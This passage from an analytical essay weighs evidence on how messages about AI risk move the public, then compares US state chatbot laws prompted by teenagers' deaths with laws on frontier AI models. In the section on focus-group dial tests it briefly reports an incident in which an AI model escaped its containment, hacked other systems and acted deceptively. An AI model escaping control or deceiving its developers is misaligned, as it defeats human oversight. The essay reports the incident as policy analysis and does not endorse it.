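Their main evidence is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, for which they wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that made them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs came first on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

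Each person saw 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared more than 3,500 times across the survey, and the order is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But a forced ranking shows only how messages compare with one another. If everyone were very slightly readier to sign a petition after reading about jobs than after reading about extinction, jobs would win by a wide margin, even if nobody would actually sign after reading either. The method also can't show whether a message works better than no message, and people were predicting their own behaviour, which nobody then observed. The average may also hide a committed minority, as in Coleman and colleagues' ranking of issues.

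The wording of individual messages also matters, because each theme had only three. One mental health message, a complaint from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result. This was the closest thing to a victim's own story that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, and they conclude that plain statements of risk did better than vivid storytelling. Their survey therefore supports talking about jobs and children, but gives no support for telling the story of one injured person.

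Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though such weapons could kill millions. A disaster's strangeness may therefore put people off more than its size.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and another for Blue State, a campaign agency. In July 2025 the foundation announced *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people to find the groups closest to taking civic action on AI. These researchers want a message that can build a public movement, so they have reason to test messages honestly but also to want a clear winner.

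Warnings about extinction do much better when people rate messages one at a time. For Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults, who listened to recordings of five messages and rated how persuasive each was from 0 to 100. The top message, about companies using creative work without permission, scored 75.4. One about workers scored 72.2, and one about "runaway risks" and human control scored 70.4, just five points below the top. Each message also proposed a different remedy, so people may have been rating the remedy as much as the harm.

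Clearer Thinking got a similar result in October 2025, when it asked 403 people to rate 16 concerns about AI. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, while most of the others received very similar ratings. Ranking the same answers would have made the small differences between those similar concerns look important.

People's answers also depend on what they are asked to give reasons for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, people rated extinction and the replacement of humans among the top reasons for not developing advanced AI. The institute campaigns for a pause, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But the result is plausible, because someone who finds a story about jobs the best reason to sign a petition about AI may still think extinction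 is the best reason not to build a superhuman system.

### A trial with a real petition

The strongest evidence against extinction messages comes from a trial that measured action, run by Social Change Lab, which studies how movements succeed. In the funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's director planned experiments with eight versions of a message in Britain and the United States. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that the lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Messages about harm to the environment scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

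The scores appear to be relative, with the most effective message set at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Still, the extinction message did badly in a randomised trial, which is harder to dismiss than a ranking. If the lab kept to eight versions, each had about 430 readers, enough to detect a difference of about d = 0.19 between two of them. The message about job losses also did worse than a poll about people's worries would suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where people cared about their jobs but thought retraining was their own responsibility.

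Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This fits the experiments in which people punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly, and Keck and Sikkink's view that campaigns need someone to blame. Diffusion found a similar pattern when it mapped the reasoning of 48 focus group participants. Those who talked about machines outrunning humanity tended to sound resigned, while those who talked about rich companies writing the rules tended to demand action. Participants' approval of the winning message rose fastest when the speaker called the companies' behaviour "robbery". A campaigner could warn of extinction and still name the companies taking the risk, so these findings are partly advice about how to deliver the warning.

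The essay's other evidence is weaker. PauseAI, a group that campaigns over extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and a town council can refuse planning permission for a data centre, whereas no single authority can block superhuman AI. The essay also reports a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of them from the same foundation, describe that concern as steady at around 60%, so the figures evidently depend a good deal on the question asked.

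### The victim of a nerve agent

Whichever harm a campaigner chooses, she must also decide whether to tell one person's story. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, compared individual stories with statistics among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, faked videos, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Each participant read one version and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

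Concern rose after every story, and more after those about an individual. The difference was statistically significant (p = .016) but tiny, with a coefficient of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.03, so the true value could plausibly be between almost nothing and about 0.12. The large studies of charity appeals also found small effects or none.

Vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the difference (0.04 of the 0.06), and the rest was indistinguishable from zero. Ward and colleagues conclude that individual victims raise concern because their stories are more vivid. The analysis has the same weakness as Gross's work on sympathy and prison sentences, since people who were already worried about AI may have found the stories more vivid.

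The most compelling story featured an identified victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was also the only hypothetical one; the others came from news reports. This is encouraging for campaigners who have no real victim to show, and it agrees with the experiment in which people felt for an imagined Mary 200 years from now. But a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera, so the weapon might be what made the story compelling.

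Ward and colleagues don't include loss of human control over AI among the subjects they name. A nerve agent is a familiar kind of weapon, and a person has to decide to use it. The experiment can't show whether an invented victim would make a disaster caused by an uncontrolled AI system more believable. Too many specific details might make the disaster sound like a film.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a very small test that included a story about losing control of AI. He gave each of 100 people one of four texts: the views of worried experts, an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a hypothetical story in which people gradually lose control. He then asked how the text had changed their views, on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). The story averaged 1.88, and the other texts averaged between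 1.24 and 1.52. The story also scored highest on support for federal regulation, at 2.04, compared with 1.60 or less for the others.

With 25 readers for each text, only a very large difference would have been reliable, and the differences found were smaller than that. Some of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, there was no comparison text on another subject, and people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. The pilot is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence on its own.

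### Whether one fear crowds out another

Many critics of extinction messages worry more that the messages will draw attention away from people AI is already harming than that they will fail. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this worry in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three took place in the United States, and the second also took place in Britain. Participants saw the headlines and opening sentences of five news stories about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then judged what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

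Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing these immediate harms, by 0.18 points, but the third experiment gave only weak support for this.

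One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop fell just short of the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent distraction, but they haven't ruled out a small one.

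Hoes and Gilardi also tested a narrower claim than the critics make. People can worry about two problems at once more easily than parliaments can find time, or foundations can find money, for both. If the few officials who work on AI spend their time on extinction risk, they could neglect other problems even if public concern about those problems doesn't change. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition and for AI policies too, but their article doesn't report the results.

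Hoes and Gilardi's finding is nonetheless useful to both kinds of campaigner, since warning about extinction needn't reduce public concern about chatbots. But it doesn't show that concern about chatbots makes people worry about extinction, which Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy relies on. Some participants read only about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi don't discuss whether this made them more worried about catastrophe.

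### An audience that was already worried

There is less evidence about how audiences respond to the full case that AI will cause extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

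Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

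These people had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world, and 93% of them agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters with the same wording, 70% agreed. About 180 people attended the talk, and half of them are missing from the results. Forty answered the first survey but not the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average would rise even if nobody changed their mind. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously.

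Self-selection also limits what the event can show about fear of death. If some people avoid reminders of their own mortality, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, those people probably didn't come to a talk with "everyone dies" in the title.

Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that a plain argument can persuade a curious person who hasn't heard it before, and that it may be less persuasive to people who already know it.

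The message that persuades gatekeepers or legislators need not be the one that brings people out to protest, and curious people with an hour to spare may be the right audience for some campaigns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends other messages for the public, but also credits the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians. A three-person team did this, presumably by making their case at greater length than a leaflet allows.

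### Agreement without urgency

Polls from 2026 show that many Americans already support limits on building the most capable AI models. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. The pollsters didn't tell them about any victim before asking for their views. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 8% disagreed.

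This support depends heavily on the alternative. The same voters made several choices between two policies:

| Policies offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

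The ban would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. Although 82% had agreed with a similar proposal that would take effect later, only 21% chose the ban when they could have safety standards instead. People readily agree with a cautious statement on its own, and the institute, which argues for regulation, got its highest figures from such statements. The 21% is more discouraging for Yudkowsky and Soares, because their opponents in any real debate will offer something milder than a ban.

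Believing in the danger doesn't make people treat it as urgent either. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% expected it and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The figures are rounded, but the difference is clearly small. On this evidence, a campaign that convinced the whole country that AI would probably kill everyone might hardly change how people rank AI against the cost of living.

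People may need to see that an AI catastrophe is possible. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present concerns such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then moving to catastrophic risks, and ending with specific regulations.

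In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked into other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible.

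The incident was effective in the messages without a dead child or a grieving parent. It showed that an AI system could escape its developers' control, whereas a chatbot's part in a suicide shows that a product can be dangerous even while its developers control it. If Engagious is right, campaigners worried about losing control of AI may need a known event more than a known victim. This also fits Trippenbach and colleagues' account of why people could imagine a nuclear war.

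The evidence is weak, however. Engagious ran focus groups without a control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics. People in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which makes it harder to tell what the talk of catastrophe added.

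### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a present victim's story raises support for limits on frontier development. Ward and colleagues measured concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people act, but not what they would demand. Social Change Lab's trial used a general petition for AI regulation, which people who want quite different laws can sign. Engagious combined present harms and catastrophe in one script, so nobody can separate their effects.

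A researcher could settle much of the argument by randomly giving people one of four texts: a true story about someone a chatbot has harmed, a plain argument that superhuman AI could kill everyone, both together, or an unrelated article. She would then ask separately about rules for chatbots, such as age limits, and about limits on frontier development, such as a halt to training until companies can show they can control the result.

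If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, the victim's story should raise support for both the chatbot rules and limits on frontier development. But Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that it should mainly raise support for the chatbot rules, and that only the plain argument should do much for the limits. Responses from people who read both texts would show whether the two messages help each other, as Engagious believes, or whether following a victim's story with a warning of catastrophe makes each seem less credible.

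The experiment would need nearly 6,300 people, about 1,570 for each of the four texts, to detect a difference of d = 0.10 between any two texts. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that, so a sample of that size is feasible.

Because 82% of voters already agree that companies should wait for proof of control, another agree-or-disagree question would leave little room for any message to raise support. A better design would have people choose between a limit on frontier development and a milder rule, or between either of these and something else they want from government, and then offer them a real letter to their representative demanding one specific law. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted longer than Portuguese sympathy for refugees did.

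## What followed when AI had named victims

Since late 2024, several American families have said publicly that an AI chatbot helped cause their child's death. The response is a rough real-world test of whether identified victims change rules, because some of the same lawmakers were deciding what to do about catastrophic AI risk at about the same time.

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, and Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Adam Raine, the Californian sixteen-year-old, had confided in ChatGPT. All three families sued. Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, told her daughter's story on national television. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, and Adam's parents, Matt and Maria Raine, told their sons' stories to Congress. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack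 down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in April 2026 they and hundreds of others signed a letter to the leaders of two Senate committees, and that the parents planned to attend when senators worked on the bill they wanted.

These cases fit Keck and Sikkink's description closely. In each, a child came to bodily harm, and the family traces the harm to a company in a few steps. The companies haven't accepted that account. Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, settled the Florida and Colorado suits in January 2026 without disclosing the terms or admitting liability, according to *98 Bills. 34 States. The AI Chatbot Crackdown Is Here* (2026).

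### Twelve states

California moved early. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, when Sewell's case was already public and Adam was still alive. Padilla later said Adam's death made the issue hit especially close to home, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. That October, the Raines and 153 other bereaved parents urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign two child-safety bills, Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025) reports. Newsom signed SB 243 a week later and spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people.

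SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user. Companies must have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the conversation is artificial (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). They must also remind minors to take breaks, keep sexually explicit images from them, and tell the state's health department how often they referred users to crisis services. Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, in 2025.

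Nine more states enacted chatbot laws in the first half of 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii followed, and in the autumn California and New York each passed a second, stronger law, bringing the total for 2026 to twelve states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve in the first half of the year alone, but it names only eleven, including California and New York, which had passed their first laws in 2025. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) lists the same eleven states without claiming that all of them acted in 2026.

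The number also depends on which laws and bills are included. Nevada and Utah have laws on chatbots that offer mental health care, and by May Tennessee's legislature had passed two bills that neither list includes.

All of the laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to direct anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Most add protections for minors, such as bans on sexual content and simulated romance. The laws differ in details such as how often the reminder must appear. Five states require one every three hours for all users, while Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors.

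The autumn laws go much further. Newsom signed California's on 10 September 2026, and a picture in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding her son's photograph at an event that day. The bill is popularly called Adam's Law, according to Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026). Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors can use a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

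New York's law, signed on 28 October, bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s. A chatbot may not claim to have emotions, flatter a child or encourage secrecy. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, at the signing, Governor Kathy Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose sixteen-year-old son had died. The law's loose wording could cause trouble later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

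Most chatbot bills failed, however. By November 2026, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 of them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen grades bills by how well they would protect minors, and its grades suggest that bills dealing only with extreme harms did better than those restricting manipulative features. Its *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, last updated on 20 May, lists 15 bills of the first kind that had either failed or become law in 2026, and four of them became law. It lists another 21 that would have restricted manipulative features, in some cases unless a parent consented, and only one of those became law.

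That gap overstates the difference, because a legislature with several competing bills usually passes one and drops the rest. It also leaves out the two autumn laws, which Public Citizen puts in the stronger category. But it suggests that legislators who wanted to respond to the deaths often chose the smallest adequate response.

### Lawsuits and Congress

Lawsuits may have changed chatbots sooner than legislation did. Character.AI and Meta had barred minors from their AI chatbots by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), before most of the state laws existed. In December 2025 more than 40 attorneys general had demanded that developers stop chatbots from encouraging users' delusions, and in January Kentucky's attorney general had filed the first suit against Character.AI on behalf of a state. Eight states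 sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

Identified victims make wrongful-death suits possible, and settlements and legal bills give a company a reason to change its product even if no executive, juror or voter feels sympathy. A family bringing such a suit has to show that a particular person died and that the defendant is responsible, so nobody can bring one over a death that a future AI system might cause. A campaign about catastrophic risk therefore lacks this legal pressure as well as the emotional appeal of identified victims. Attorneys general are partly an exception, since they can enforce consumer protection law on behalf of the public.

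In Congress the families have had support from both parties but have not yet got what they want. They favour the GUARD Act, led by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, which would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots expose children to sexual content. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously. A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, would instead give parents "family accounts" to control their children's use, and OpenAI has responded favourably to it. In their April letter the parents criticised proposals that contain only the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support".

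Others object to the CHATBOT Act for the opposite reason. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the government shouldn't prescribe how parents supervise teenagers.

In June the House passed a package on children's online safety by a large majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, which also cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless". One of the four proposals was the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal first introduced in 2022. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate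 panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The act still wasn't law, although bereaved parents had lobbied for it for years with photographs of their children and had supporters in both parties.

### What the industry could accept

Companies helped to shape some of the state laws. Early in 2026, bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, with similar changes that favoured the industry. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes three of them:

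- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots that sit inside another service, which could have excused Meta and Google.
- The bills limited who could sue. In the strictest cases only the attorney general could enforce them, so a family like the Raines could not have brought a claim under the law.
- The rules for minors applied only in narrow circumstances. In Hawaii a company had to know, or be reasonably certain, that the user was a child. In Arizona the child had to hold an account.

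Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing, but this doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google and OpenAI, told Transformer he had seen no model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". He also said the rules on minors were narrow because a company can only be sure of a user's age by collecting more information about everyone.

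Five of the six bills became law in some form, and Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth. Nebraska's bill seemed to have failed in March, but legislators added it to another bill. Amendments may have removed some of the exemptions, so the final laws could be stronger than the drafts.

Most of the laws also exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, including virtual assistants and office tools, according to MultiState. A law that defines companion chatbots narrowly might therefore not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which Adam Raine had used before his death, the best known of the cases. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid part of this problem because their laws cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation.

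The industry's role makes it harder to claim that the victims won. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that such bills would cement the status quo while legislators "feel like they did their job". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained that the industry had killed or gutted chatbot bills in many states. On this view, the deaths made it hard for legislatures to do nothing, and companies then offered them an easy way to act.

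The autumn laws are evidence against the most pessimistic version of that view. OpenAI supported California's law, but independent audits and possible liability are expensive concessions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports significant opposition from technology and business groups in New York, but the Assembly still passed the bill unanimously.

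### Rules without victims

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, in September 2025, two weeks before he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI models) and to follow them. Nobody had died in the sort of disaster it addresses. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before, and then asked a group of academics to advise him. SB 53 drew on their report.

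New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, two months before the Raines sued OpenAI. The bill required the largest developers to test for extreme risks and report serious incidents to the attorney general, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Trade groups fought it. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act and Support New York AI* called the bill a "legal minefield" and objected that it compelled companies to speak. Governor Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

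In 2026 the pressure came largely from people who build the technology. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September leading companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House, but its commitments were voluntary. That month Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block dangerous models. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law.

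The people behind these measures had expertise or inside knowledge rather than an injury. They resemble the scientists who pressed Soviet leaders to limit nuclear testing more than they resemble Amnesty's letter writers. Rapid advances in AI capabilities made their warnings harder to dismiss, as did security incidents such as the escaped OpenAI model that horrified Engagious's focus groups. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September. The word "panic" in the headline suggests fear more than sympathy.

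These influences arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. For example, an employee who signs a letter because of a new model's abilities is at once an insider, an expert and a witness to a capability advance.

| | Chatbots | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| State law, 2025 | California's SB 243; New York's first chatbot law | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| State law, 2026 | Stronger laws in California and New York; first laws in ten other states | Not covered by the chatbot laws |
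| Federal action | Bills passed by the House and by Senate committees | Voluntary accord; three major proposals, none of them law |
| Main demand on companies | Change how the product treats children | Disclose and manage extreme risks |

### Other reasons the chatbot bills did well

The table seems to show that identified victims help a campaign, but the two causes also differed in many other ways. The chatbot cases had several advantages that would have helped even if nobody had known the children's names.

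These victims were children, but adults have come to harm too. CalMatters, which published Lecher's report, mentions a growing number of cases in which chatbots seem to have fed users' delusions. Those adults are also identified victims, yet the strictest rules in California and New York protect only minors. This suggests that youth and blamelessness matter a good deal in addition to identification, as Keck and Sikkink's word "vulnerable" implies. Legislators also find it easier to restrict what children may do than what adults may do, regardless of who has been hurt.

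Republican states such as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed the chatbot bills, as did Democratic states such as Oregon and Washington. President Trump's administration has discouraged states from regulating AI, but his executive order on a national framework asked Congress not to override state laws on child safety. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), this request cleared the way for chatbot laws, while the threat of a federal override discouraged other state efforts. Legislators therefore had a practical reason to prefer a chatbot bill to a frontier bill, even if no constituent had mentioned a victim.

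The remedies were cheap as well. A company can add a reminder that appears every three hours at almost no cost, but it might lose a fortune and its lead over competitors by delaying a powerful model. For much the same reason, governments banned blinding lasers but failed to agree on landmines at the same conference.

Campaigners could also build on earlier work. Legislators had spent years on social media and children, and New York already had a law against addictive feeds. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle the states' claims that it had damaged teenagers' mental health. Price's finding about grafting new norms on to accepted ones would lead us to expect a chatbot bill to progress quickly in these conditions.

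A campaign about extinction can name OpenAI or Google as easily as one about a teenager's death can, so having an identifiable company to blame explains less than it might seem to. The difference is that, in the teenager's case, people believe the company has already done the harm.

Organised pressure may have turned the families' stories into legislators' votes. When New York's bill passed, Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, thanked Maria Raine for speaking out but gave more credit to the thousands of parents who had contacted legislators. The group had also been talking to legislators almost daily. The parents' contact with legislators resembles the constituents' telephone calls in the Michigan experiment. Hochul was also running for re-election and had made reining in technology companies part of her campaign.

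The geography of the laws is limited evidence against a simple link between a local death and a local law. California and Colorado, where two of the three teenagers lived, passed laws, but four bills failed in 2026 in Florida, where Sewell Setzer lived. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed laws although none of the three families lived there. The publicity may still have had a wider effect, because national news about a boy in California could have moved a legislator in Idaho. Many states' hearings also included the experiences of other chatbot users.

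Governments can pass binding rules about a disaster that has had no victims, as California and New York did. Identified victims don't guarantee a law even in favourable conditions, as Florida and the Kids Online Safety Act show. We can't tell from this comparison how many of the chatbot laws would have passed without the Raines and the other families. To find out, we would need similar states with similar bills that differed only in whether legislators had heard about the deaths, and by 2026 every legislature had heard.

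Influence may even have run the other way, with general fear of AI building support for the law on children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the law amid growing warnings about existential risks from AI. Some frightened voters may have welcomed any law that restrained AI, and supported this one because it was available.

### From chatbots to frontier models

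In December 2025, more than 150 parents asked New York Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act unchanged, the clearest sign of the spread of concern that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. They wrote in a letter published by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) that some of them had lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media. They argued that companies had hidden the dangers of social media from families and would do the same with frontier models.

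Among the "catastrophic" failures that should stop a release, the letter lists a model that encourages children to harm themselves alongside one that helps to produce biological weapons and one that evades its own safety checks. The bill, as the legislature passed it, was narrower. A harm was critical only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, so the death of one teenager would not have qualified. The parents were supporting a law that would probably not have saved their own children. Campaigners on catastrophic risk want concern for individual victims to widen in this way to larger harms.

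But the legislature had passed the RAISE Act six months earlier, so the parents can't have been the reason it reached Hochul. She also signed it with changes, so they didn't get their main request. Their letter is evidence that grief over a present harm can extend to concern about a future one, at least when an organisation connects the two. We can learn little from it about how often this happens, because parents who saw no connection had no reason to sign.

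Some legislators work on both chatbot harms and frontier AI risks. Alex Bores began with concern about catastrophe, sponsoring the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly before he sponsored the chatbot law, for which he cited Adam Raine's death. Adam Schiff has proposed a frontier bill in the Senate and is the lead Democratic sponsor of a chatbot bill introduced in June 2026, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Working on one bill may teach a lawmaker how AI companies operate and help with the next, but neither career shows that a chatbot death led anyone to support limits on frontier models.

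None of the chatbot laws described here limits how capable a model a company may train. One of the Tennessee bills comes closest in form because it would ban training a chatbot to be manipulative, but it concerns the chatbot's behavior rather than its capability. California's independent audits could matter more in the long run. In the same week as Adam's Law, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for independent auditors of AI tools. Auditors who begin by checking how chatbots treat children might later check whether a company can control a frontier model, but legislators would first have to pass a law requiring those checks.

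Exempting child safety could also keep the two causes apart. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. If Congress overrode them but exempted child safety, as Trump's order asked, it could preserve Adam's Law while weakening SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Parents concerned mainly about chatbots would then have less reason to oppose the bill, and campaigners on frontier AI could lose some of their most persuasive allies.
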